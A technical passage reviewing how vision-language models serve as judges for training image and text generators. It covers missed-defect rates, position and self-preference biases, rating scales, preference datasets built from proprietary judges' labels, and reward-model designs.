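The best-tested cause of missed errors is a bias against reporting defects. In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to find deformed, missing or extra body parts in generated images from five datasets. When prompted with a simple question, GPT-4o flagged only 13.5% of the defective images (its *recall*), but 80.7% of the images it flagged were defective (its *precision*).

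Without retraining the models, the researchers then showed each one ten labelled examples, had a language model rewrite the instructions, and made a separate call for each kind of defect with a close-up of the relevant region. GPT-4o's recall rose to 86.5%, while its precision fell only to 76.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall rose from 43.5% to 90.6%, and its precision fell from 81.7% to 75.5%. Burgess and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge they needed.

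That is only partly convincing, because at least half of the test images were defective. If two thirds were, a model that flagged every image would have 100% recall and 67% precision. On the same assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures imply that it flagged about 20% of clean images before the changes and 59% afterwards. Its d′, a measure of how well it tells defective images from clean ones, rose from about 0.7 to 1.1, so it did improve, but much of the higher recall came from a lower threshold for flagging images.

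Burgess and colleagues also tested the changes separately on one of the datasets. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. GPT-4o scored 0.17 with a single plain call, 0.25 with rewritten instructions, 0.27 with separate close-up calls and 0.72 with labelled examples. The examples may have shown the model what people regard as a defect and how often to expect one.

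Other explanations are still largely conjecture:

- **Image resolution.** A deformed finger may cover only a tiny part of a picture. The gain from close-ups fits this explanation, but the same change also asked about one defect at a time, so either could be responsible.
- **Encoders trained to match captions.** Many VLMs read images through an encoder trained much like CLIP, which has little reason to record details that captions rarely mention, such as whether a guitarist's hand has five fingers or six.
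- **Few defective images in training.** Burgess and colleagues suggest this themselves but did not test it. MagicAssessor, a VLM fine-tuned on labelled defects, had a recall of 72.0% on their datasets. This shows that such training can help, but not that a lack of it caused the original failures.

A developer can narrow down why a judge missed an error by showing the judge an enlarged crop of it. If the judge now detects the error, it was probably too small in the full image. If the judge describes the error but still approves the image, its threshold is too lenient. If the judge can't detect the error even in the crop, better instructions are unlikely to be enough.

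Specialised tools can help a judge even if it is unclear why the judge misses errors. In *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, Do, Yoon and colleagues gave judges the output of an artifact detector, an object detector, an image-quality scorer and a model that describes aesthetics. On one benchmark, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores for individual images and human scores rose from 0.72 to 0.80, above the quality scorer's 0.75. In comparisons of generated images, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 61.8% to 60.8%. This may be because each tool assesses only one image at a time.

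### Building a perturbation set for one's own generator

A public test may not contain the errors that a particular generator makes. A few hundred pairs of images are enough for a first test of one's own:

1. **List the likely errors.** Look through several hundred of the generator's outputs and choose four to six kinds of error that people would object to. Include at least one kind that violates physics, since judges are weak there.
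2. **Choose good images.** Take them from the generator itself, using prompts like those planned for training.
3. **Introduce one error into each.** An editing model can change a count, a position or a word. For malformed bodies, Zhang and colleagues masked one region, had another model repaint it several times from different random seeds, and kept versions with a single clear defect.
4. **Make harmless edits too.** Use the same editing model, so that these images carry the same traces of editing. Changing a detail that the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of a curtain, works well.
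5. **Have several people check every pair.** Discard failed edits and disputed cases. When Burgess and colleagues had ten people look for deformed hands, the majority vote found only 61.8% of the defects in the original labels.
6. **Run the judge exactly as in training.** Use the same instructions, image size and form of verdict. For comparisons, show each pair in both orders.
7. **Count lower, equal and higher scores separately.** Then subtract the rate for harmless edits:

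net detection = share of flawed images that score lower − share of harmlessly edited images that score lower

If the score falls after 70% of errors and 25% of harmless edits, net detection is the difference, 45 percentage points. If it falls after 60% of harmless edits instead, net detection is only 10 points, and something other than the error causes most of the drops. Each kind of error needs about 50 pairs, which still leaves a margin of up to 14 points either way at 95% confidence.

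For group-relative training, the size of the drop also matters. The developer should compare it with the standard deviation of scores within a group of images generated for the same prompt. If an extra finger lowers the score by 0.02 and the scores in a typical group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the error lowers the image's advantage by only about 0.1. The judge has detected the error, but other differences between the images will largely determine which ones the generator learns from.

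## Correcting for order, self-preference and score scale

The position in which a judge sees an output, the model that produced it, and the rating scale can also affect the judge's verdict, regardless of the output's quality. Developers can correct much of this without retraining the judge, by changing how they collect and combine its verdicts.

### Judging each pair in both orders

Many judges that compare two outputs are biased towards the one shown first or the one shown second. To measure this *position bias*, a developer runs every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and counts how often the same output wins both times.

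Suppose a judge is right 72% of the time when the better answer comes first and 58% when it comes second. In random order it is right 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to keep only the pairs on which both orders give the same winner. If the two verdicts err independently:

both right = 0.72 × 0.58 = 0.418

both wrong = 0.28 × 0.42 = 0.118

pairs kept = 0.418 + 0.118 = 0.54, of which 0.418 / 0.536 = 78% are right

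If a judge's errors in the two orders were independent, keeping only the pairs where its verdicts agree would discard nearly half of the pairs and raise accuracy from 65% to 78%. Real gains are smaller because the judge looks at the same images both times, and if it overlooks a sixth finger in one order, it will probably overlook it in the other.

*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 was right on 62.9% of VL-RewardBench pairs when it judged them in a single order. When it judged them in both orders, it gave the same verdict on 80.1% of pairs and was right both times on 52.9% of all pairs, so keeping only the pairs with consistent verdicts raised accuracy to only 66%. It was wrong both times on 27% of pairs, about twice the 14% that independent errors would produce. On a sample of Multimodal RewardBench, the same filter raised accuracy more, from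 81% to 87%.

### How strong position bias is

In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) had five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, compare two edits of the same photograph. Swapping the order of the edits changed up to 60.9% of a judge's verdicts, while repeating the question in the same order changed only 1.0% to 10.5%. Choosing at random, with no ties allowed, would change 50%.

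Stable answers to repeated questions are not evidence that a judge is free of position bias. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, found that the judge preferred human-edited videos to AI-edited ones 55.6% of the time when it saw the human edit first and 20.2% when it saw the human edit second, although repeated runs in the same order agreed closely.

Judges differ in which position they prefer. In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested three early open VLMs on judging how well images matched their prompts. InternVL-Chat-1.5 picked the better image 75.8% of the time when it came first and 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the opposite preference, with figures of 31.1% and 73.0%. Idefics2-8B was consistent but inaccurate, scoring 32.6% in both orders.

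### What to do when the two orders disagree

Discarding contradictory pairs is simple, but it mostly removes close pairs, which may be the ones a good generator can learn most from. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps them. It records a tie if the two orders produce different winners, and if one order produces a tie and the other a winner, it records the winner.

Numerical comparisons allow a finer correction. To train an image compressor, *VLIC* (2025) uses a VLM to compare two reconstructions and score which is closer to the original, on a scale from −5 to 5, in both orders and with several random seeds. Suppose positive scores favour A, and the judge gives +3 when A comes first and −1 when B does. If the image shown first gets a fixed bonus, that bonus is 2, and the average score, +1, is the judge's preference without it. *VLIC* also discards pairs on which the VLM disagrees with LPIPS, an older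 measure of visual similarity. This guards against some of the errors the VLM makes in both orders.

Jwa and colleagues use a judge's contradictory verdicts to improve its instructions. When GPT-4.1's verdict on a pair of responses changes with their order, it writes new criteria for that pair, judges again, and revises its general instructions based on the result. On VL-RewardBench, this raised the share of pairs judged consistently from 80.1% to 94.0% and the share judged correctly in both orders from 52.9% to 64.8%, but used 3.9 times as much text. Taking the majority of five verdicts used even more text and raised the share judged correctly in both orders only to 53.7%.

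Developers who train their own judge can reduce order bias during training. Kumar and colleagues noticed that their judge, MJ1, chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although the correct answers were split evenly between the two positions. They added a reward for reversing its preference when the responses were swapped, along with the references to them in its reasoning. MJ1 then chose the two positions almost equally often. A judge can also earn this reward by being consistently wrong, so they combined it with a separate reward for correct verdicts.

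How much position bias harms preference data depends on how the developer orders the pairs. If the order is random, the bias mostly adds wrong labels at random. But if an older model's output always comes first and the new generator's always comes second, the bias favors the same model in every pair, and DPO will train on that bias as if it were a preference about quality.

### Separating self-preference from quality

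*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate outputs from itself or its model family, at equal quality. It is harder to measure than position bias, because a strong model may rate its own captions highly simply because they are good. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, propose a method, Philautia-Eval, that separates the two:

1. Twelve VLMs each write a caption for 4,500 photographs, which gives 54,000 captions.
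2. All twelve score every caption, once with human-written reference captions and once without. This gives 1.296 million scores.
3. For each judge, the method averages the scores it gave to each model's captions, subtracts the judge's overall mean and divides by its standard deviation. This removes differences in strictness. DeepSeek-VL2, for example, gave an average of 0.82 out of 1, and Molmo 0.49.
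4. For each caption writer, it does the same across the twelve judges, which removes differences in caption quality.

The remainder shows how much a judge's opinion of a model differs from the other judges' opinions. A model's remainder when it judges its own captions is its *philautia score*, after the Greek for self-love. Zero means no self-preference, and with twelve judges the highest possible score is about 3.3.

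All twelve models had positive scores, with and without references. If the signs were random and independent, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The table shows eight of the models, and its last column shows how a combination of five judges, described below, rated each model's captions.

| Model | Own captions, with references | Own captions, without references | Rated by combined judge |
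|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Molmo-7B | 2.62 | 0.86 | −0.26 |

Reference captions lowered some scores and raised others, so they are not a reliable correction. Qwen's 0.49 is probably too low, because LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen's captions such low ratings that they stretched the scale for that row. Without LLaVA-1.5 as a judge, Qwen scored 0.93.

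The models also favoured some related models. Four are built on Qwen language models, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive. Only one other combination of four models had more positive scores. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30), which reuse parts of its design or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no known connection, also favoured each other, so choosing a judge from another family does not guarantee neutrality.

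### How much of it is bias

The philautia score shows that a judge differs from the others, but not by how many points. If the other eleven agree closely, a small difference can produce a score of 3. The method also measures quality by the judges' collective opinion, without human ratings of these captions. A model that notices a detail the others miss would describe it, rate the description highly and appear biased.

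Some cases, however, are plainly errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a stack of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. It then gave this caption a perfect score, well above its average of 0.76, while most other judges scored the caption below their own averages. The model seems to have misread the photograph the same way when judging as when writing the caption, as one would expect.

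Research on text judges has controlled for quality in more ways, and its results are more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 language models on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews earlier studies. In one, only about half of the reported cases of self-preference passed a stricter statistical test. In another, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the bias by a third to a half.

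*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for text judges, measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than human labelers do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. Most pairings still showed some self-preference. Applying this design to captions would show how much of Koyama and colleagues' result is bias.

### Combining several judges

Koyama and colleagues also tested Pomms, a weighted combination of judges fitted to human ratings of captions. A version with GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 had a philautia score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Its rank correlation with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one dataset (0.564 against 0.561) and slightly lower on another (0.590 against 0.615). A version with only the first three models had a higher correlation than either on both datasets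 (0.566 and 0.627), but its philautia score was 0.45, higher than the five-model version's.

Some of this reduction is automatic, since the average of several judges' scores cannot differ from the group as much as one judge's scores can. Averaging is still useful for training, because a generator gains less from a high score by any one judge. But combining judges doesn't correct for preferences they share or errors they all miss, and running five judges takes far more computation than running one.

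### Words or numbers

Judges may also use a scale differently than its designer intended. Chen, Du and colleagues had 15 VLMs rate how well images matched their prompts, on numerical scales and on verbal ones such as "Extremely Poor, Poor, Average, Good, Outstanding". They then checked how often the better image received the higher rating, counting ties as errors. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

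| Judge | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 | Five words | Ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.3 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 57.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.5 | 57.1 | 49.4 | 56.1 | 62.4 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 (open) | 27.6 | 75.8 | 35.3 | 73.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (open) | 34.6 | 31.1 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open) | 26.7 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
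| Average of 15 judges | 32.3 | 37.6 | 32.3 | 35.6 | 31.7 |

The paper concludes that verbal ratings are generally more accurate and steadier than numerical ones, and Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeat this in the published version. The table supports this conclusion only for some judges. A five-word scale helped Qwen-VL-Chat but made GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra and LLaVA-1.5-7B worse, and the 0-to-10 scale had the best average.

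Position bias may also explain some of the apparent effect of the scale. InternVL's 75.8% and Qwen's 31.1% on the scale from 0 to 10 are exactly their scores from the order experiment when the better image came first.

A developer can combine words and numbers by describing what the scores mean. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) trains an image generator with a judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10. The judge's instructions define 6 as a normal pass, 7 or 8 as a clear success with minor defects, and 1 to 3 as a major defect. This kind of scale is a sensible default, but the developer should still compare a few scales on labelled groups of the generator's own images.

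### Clustered and noisy scores

Judges tend to use only a few values of any scale they are given. In *MJ-Bench*, Prometheus-Vision-13B was 64.3% accurate with ties excluded and 11.8% accurate with ties counted as errors, so it must have tied on about 82% of pairs. Ties remove the training signal, as with the 1-to-5 scores that *PromptEcho* tested.

*Stable-Layers* (2026), which trains a model to split pictures into layers, spreads out the judge's scores by adding a second round of scoring. The judge first scores each candidate alone, then sees the candidates side by side in a grid and rescores them relative to one another. The second round may also exaggerate trivial differences.

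*AR-GRPO* (2025) rounded the continuous outputs of CLIP and HPSv2 to three values, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so that the generator could not gain reward from tiny increases. Unlike spreading, which helps when a judge detects real differences but gives equal scores, rounding helps when the differences in score are meaningless.

Even strong judges can be quite noisy. Huang, Song and Chen had their judges score the same 200 edits twice, from 1 to 10 on three criteria. By a conservative estimate, the average rating changed by 0.9 to 1.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.3 to 1.5 for Gemini 3.5, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for Qwen3.5. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, a one-point difference between images in a group may therefore mean very little. Averaging four independent scores halves the noise.

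### When scores and comparisons conflict

A judge that scores one answer 8 and another 6 should prefer the first when it compares them. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which DeepSeek-V3 gave these scores and then judged the pair a tie. For eight other judges, scores and direct comparisons agreed only 46% to 61% of the time on the paper's benchmark of text answers.

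One judge was trained from Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. It first learned to apply written criteria, then to prefer verdicts that did not depend on order, length or formatting. In the last stage, GRPO rewarded comparisons and single scores that matched the same reference scores. Agreement between comparisons and single scores rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so about a third of the verdicts still conflicted. Accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where the answers are about images, rose from 67.2% to 69.5%.

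When an untrained judge's scores and comparisons conflict, the comparisons are usually the better guide. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B in both formats against human preferences. Comparing instead of scoring raised its accuracy from 49.1% to 60.5% on generated images and from 58.3% to 83.7% on one benchmark of edited images. Its comparisons also varied less than its scores over five runs. For UnifiedReward, a model trained to score images, the corresponding changes were only +2.8 and −1.7 points, so training can remove most of the difference between the formats.

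### Which biases cancel within a group

Group-relative training removes some of these biases without any correction. For several outputs to one prompt, a judge's score can be written as:

score = a + k × quality + bias

Here a is the judge's leniency on this prompt, k is how widely it spreads its scores, and the bias may differ between outputs. Subtracting the group's mean removes a, just as it removes the language prior, and dividing by the standard deviation removes k. Neither step removes a bias that differs between outputs.

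Suppose three outputs have true qualities of 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them accurately except that it adds 3 points to the first because of its style. The scores are then 5, 3 and 4, and the worst output gets the highest advantage.

| Bias | Cancels when | Remains when |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | the outputs share a prompt | the developer selects the best outputs across prompts |
| Position | every output takes the same position against the same reference image, and position adds a fixed amount | the order varies from output to output |
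| Self-preference | every output gets the same bonus | some outputs resemble the judge's own more than others, or come from another model |
| Clustered scores | never | the judge gives unequal outputs the same score |

Comparing every output with the same reference image may not fully cancel position bias. If the reward is a probability and the favoured position pushes it close to 1 for every output, the differences between outputs become very small. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) scores groups of outputs against one reference image. A developer using this method can score each output twice, with the reference first and then second, and average the results.

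Self-preference is the least predictable of the four. A flat bonus for the generator's family disappears because it is the same for every answer in the group. A preference for familiar wording, however, rewards some answers more than others, just as a preference for informative or well-explained answers does. Repeated updates would then probably pull the generator towards the judge's style. The same applies to shared mistakes. If only one caption in the group mentions the imaginary beekeeper and the judge also wrongly detects him, that caption gains an advantage over the accurate ones.

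## Turning a proprietary judge's verdicts into open preference data

Many developers save the verdicts of a strong proprietary judge as a dataset, so that anyone can train on them. Whatever the judge got wrong then stays in the data. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Gather images with questions about them, or prompts for an image generator.
2. Have several models answer each question, or make several images for each prompt.
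3. Have the judge rate every output on written criteria.
4. Combine the ratings and form preference pairs, with the higher-rated output as the better one.
5. Discard ties and doubtful pairs.
6. Train a generator on the pairs with DPO, or train a reward model on them first.

### VLFeedback and Silkie

*Silkie* (2023) applied this procedure to answers about images, with GPT-4V as the judge. *VLFeedback* (2024) describes the dataset and the trained model in more detail. Li, Xie and colleagues collected 82,400 instructions with 67,000 different images, including medical images and documents. About 2,100 of the instructions are meant to elicit harmful answers. For each instruction, they drew at least four models at random from a pool of twelve, which included GPT-4V itself.

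GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the image) and ethical considerations, and gave a reason for each rating. A single call produced all the ratings for an instruction's four answers, at a reported cost of $0.004 per instruction. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating was labeled as preferred. Four answers give six pairs, so 82,400 instructions could yield about 494,000 pairs. The dataset has 399,400, so roughly a fifth of the possible pairs were presumably ties.

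On 200 random pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. On 200 pairs from the harmful requests, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 6 points.

Li, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO and called the result Silkie. It improved on every benchmark they used for general ability and hallucination. They also tried simpler ways of using GPT-4V's answers or the answer pairs. The table shows scores for perception (on the MME benchmark) and combined skills (on MM-Vet).

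| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | Perception | Combined skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest answer always preferred | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer always preferred | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
| Imitation of GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |

The ratings clearly reflect more than a preference for long answers or for GPT-4V's own answers. But imitating GPT-4V's answers did slightly better than training on its ratings in both columns. Silkie, which was trained on the ratings, gained 2.5 points on MathVista and 1.5 on MMMU, two benchmarks of harder reasoning, while imitation lowered both scores.

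*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) raises a related doubt about text models. Some of the reported gains from AI feedback may arise only because the judge is stronger than the model that wrote the answers used in earlier training. If so, training the model to imitate better answers might bring much of the same gain.

### VisionPrefer

Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, used the same procedure for generated images. Their dataset, VisionPrefer, has 179,000 prompts and 1.2 million preferences. The original prompts came from users of an image generator, and 15% of them named the artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu et al. therefore had GPT-4 rewrite prompts to remove such style words, and the dataset includes both versions.

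Four versions of Stable Diffusion and similar generators produced the images, four per prompt. GPT-4V rated them from 1 to 5 on prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity (whether objects have their proper shape) and harmlessness, with a separate call for each criterion. The labelling took about 15 days.

GPT-4V's preferences matched human preferences in roughly 70% of pairs on two existing datasets. Qualified annotators agree with each other 65.3% of the time on one dataset and 78.1% on the other. GPT-4V's separate ratings matched human preferences better than its direct rankings did. *GenArena* later found the opposite for Qwen3-VL-8B.

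Wu, Huang and Wei then used DPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these preferences. People preferred the trained model's images to the original's in 59.0% to 59.4% of comparisons on three sets of prompts. Training on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of human preferences, gave win rates of 58.2% to 59.4%, so the GPT-4V labels were about as useful as human labels. But each model made 64 images per prompt, and a reward model chose the best three before people saw any, so the win rates partly reflect the reward model's selection.

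VLFeedback and VisionPrefer are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have much stronger judges than GPT-4V, and many generate all the answers with the model they are training. But older data are still used. For *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote new criteria and labels for answer pairs from VLFeedback and other datasets, and three smaller models checked them. *Omni-Reward* also takes more than 83,000 pairs directly from RLAIF-V, which open models labelled.

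### RLAIF-V: checking one claim at a time

In 2024, open VLMs were poor at rating whole answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, gave them an easier job:

1. The model in training answers the same question several times, with different random seeds.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
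4. An open VLM looks at the image and gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
5. The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable.

An answer with eight claims, one of them rejected, scores −1, while an answer with four claims, two of them rejected, scores −2. An answer that claims almost nothing scores 0 and beats both. Yu, Zhang and colleagues limit this bias toward short answers by dropping pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average difference in length is below one word, but the score still does not measure completeness.

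They compared several kinds of feedback by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on each. The table shows how often people considered the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one, and how many of the trained model's image descriptions mentioned objects that were not in the image.

| Source of the feedback | People agree | Descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
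| The same method without splitting into claims | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM-12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Before training, 54.5% of descriptions contained invented objects, and overall ratings from an open VLM did almost nothing to lower that rate. Splitting the answers made open feedback competitive with GPT-4V's for this purpose. The agreement figures look high partly because a pair that people consider equal counts as agreement, so they are not comparable with VLFeedback's 76%.

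VLFeedback's answers also came from many models, which may explain part of its weaker result. In another experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with human-corrected ones. These were more accurate, but the rate of invented objects after training rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They attribute this to the model learning superficial differences in style. Two answers from the same model differ mainly in content.

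Claim checking takes a lot of computation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, collecting the data took 48 hours and training took 6 on the same machine. Released models, including *MiniCPM-V* (2024), have nevertheless used the method.

### Writing a rubric before labelling

Claim checking finds false statements but not omissions. In 2026, several groups therefore had a model write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular item, before any judge saw the answers. For *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a pool of 300,000 instructions with rubrics. Several frontier models drafted each rubric, and a further step merged the drafts. Each criterion has a reference answer and a weight from 1 (helpful) to 3 (key), and the rubric marks which criteria are essential.

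An open judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. It does this three times and keeps the median:

reward = Σ weight × score, summed over the criteria

Two answers form a pair only if the preferred one meets nearly all essential criteria, the rejected one fails at least one or partly misses two, and their rewards differ by at least 5. A single key error lowers the reward by at most 3 points, so two answers that differ only in one key fact never form a pair. These rules keep the labels reliable but exclude the subtle visual errors that judges and generators most need to learn about.

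*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from pairs of generated images with human preference labels. For each pair, a VLM writes five rubrics that explain why the better image won. A second check discards any rubric that does not reproduce the human label, and a language model merges the rest into one rubric for the whole task. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of judging with and without a rubric. The first three rows come from Yu, Hong and colleagues, and the others from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.

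| Judge | Benchmark | Plain | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Multimodal RewardBench | 75.8 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | VL-RewardBench | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Multimodal RewardBench 2, images from text | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5 | Multimodal RewardBench 2, images from text | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multimodal RewardBench 2, images from text | 75.1 | 78.9 |

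Rubrics helped in five of the six cases, but they also gave the judges extra information. The first set of rubrics contains reference answers from stronger models, and the second draws on human labels. The human labels accounted for most of the reduction in position bias. Without a rubric, swapping the order of two images shifted the judges' preferences by 30 to 35 points. A rubric written without labelled pairs reduced the shift only to 28 to 32 points, while one written with human guidance reduced it to 9 or 10.

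The training results are less clear. Yu, Hong and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and trained the model on preference pairs made from them. Its average on three benchmarks of diagrams, charts and reasoning rose from 81.1 to 82.7 with rubric-based pairs, but fell to 75.8 with pairs based only on the outcome. The comparison leaves out pairs based on the same judge's plain ratings, so it does not show how much the rubric adds.

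Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, point out that a judge trained only on its final verdict may also learn to write a rubric that justifies a choice it has already made. They test a rubric by giving it to a second model and checking whether that model also picks the right answer. Rewarding a judge when its rubric passed this test raised its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.2% to 75.2%, but on Multimodal RewardBench only from 85.3% to 85.6%.

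### What is copied along with the labels

Some of the copied mistakes are obvious. In one VLFeedback pair, GPT-4V overlooked a white-framed clock on a wall. It gave full marks to the answer that denied the clock was there, and it gave the answer that described the clock a 1 for faithfulness. In another pair, it preferred a long, rambling description of a barn, which included invented details, to a one-sentence answer that named a cow and a calf. All the human annotators disagreed with both verdicts. The second verdict is an example of the informativeness bias that Zou and colleagues later measured.

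The judge's blind spots probably carry over to the data too. In VisionPrefer, GPT-4V gave most images the top rating for fidelity. Wu, Huang and Wei take this to mean that most images had no serious distortions, but GPT-4V may have missed them, as its successor GPT-4o often did in the tests by Burgess and colleagues. The fidelity ratings also had little effect on training. In a human comparison of fidelity, the generator trained with them beat the original model 231 times, and the one trained without them beat it 224 times.

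The harmlessness ratings, by contrast, had a large effect. On unsafe prompts, a detector flagged 4.4% of images from the generator trained with these ratings, compared with 20.2% from the one trained without them. Labels can evidently pass on what the judge detects well, along with the judge's standard for what is offensive.

The labels may also reflect the judge's preference for its own answers. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, while the next-best model got 3.95. GPT-4V was the strongest model in the pool, but Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have favoured its own style. Excluding the judge's answers from the pool removes the direct form of this bias, but the judge can still favour other models' answers that resemble its own.

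Combining judges from different model families may correct some of these errors. For image captions, *RubiCap* (2026) bases each rubric on points that most of five VLMs (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models) agree on.

Li, Fan and colleagues train a small scorer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL to score a web caption higher than an altered copy of it. This method needs no judge to label the data, but what the scorer learns depends on the alterations its developers choose.

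### Terms of use

Providers' terms may restrict training on a proprietary judge's labels. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had terms against using their services or outputs to develop competing models. The wording varied between consumer and business agreements, and providers revise it often. Developers therefore need to check the version in force when they collect labels, and whether it covers a reward model for internal use as well as a chatbot for sale. An open judge avoids these clauses, but its own licence may set other conditions.

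## Training an open critic or reward model

Developers can use preference pairs to train a VLM as a reusable judge in three ways. They can train it to output a score, to write an assessment and then output a score, or to state in words which of two outputs is better. The choice affects how long each verdict takes and how the judge tends to fail.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a *score head*, which replaces the VLM's final layer and produces a single score. The model takes a prompt, an image and one candidate output, and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. Scoring takes one forward pass per candidate and no text generation. The score comes without an explanation, so a shortcut such as rewarding length can go unnoticed.

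A *critic with a score head* writes an assessment of an output, then the head uses that text to help score the output. Developers train the critic to write using example assessments, and they train the head on preference pairs. Writing the assessment takes time, and a poor assessment makes the score less accurate. For example, if the assessment doesn't mention that an object is missing, the score probably won't reflect the error.

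A *generative judge* reads the prompt with two outputs and writes which one is better, often after reasoning step by step. Developers train it to imitate example verdicts or use reinforcement learning to reward it for picking the right winner. Its verdicts can depend on the order of the outputs and the wording of the instructions. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of outputs. Comparing every pair of eight outputs in both orders takes 8 × 7 = 56 comparisons, while a score head needs eight forward passes.

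### Comparing the designs on the same data

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained each design on about 200,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o wrote the example assessments and reasoning for the designs that needed them. The table shows percent accuracy on each benchmark, averaged over its categories. The middle column excludes the safety and bias category and is calculated from the published category scores.

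| Design | Multimodal RewardBench | Without safety and bias | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score head | 64.5 | 68.1 | 75.6 |
| Critic with a score head | 63.9 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| Generative judge, untrained | 64.4 | 62.2 | 53.1 |
| Generative judge, names the winner only | 69.3 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| Generative judge, reasons first | 72.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 |
| The same with reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 82.2 | 79.3 | 71.4 |

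The score head seems weak on Multimodal RewardBench only because it scored 42.9% on safety and bias. Without that category, it is level with the two generative judges trained only to imitate examples, and ahead of the untrained one. The category may also be a poor test. Two scorers of different sizes that Li, Fan and colleagues trained by the same method scored 99.8% and 18.7% on it, apparently because one favoured short answers and the other long ones.

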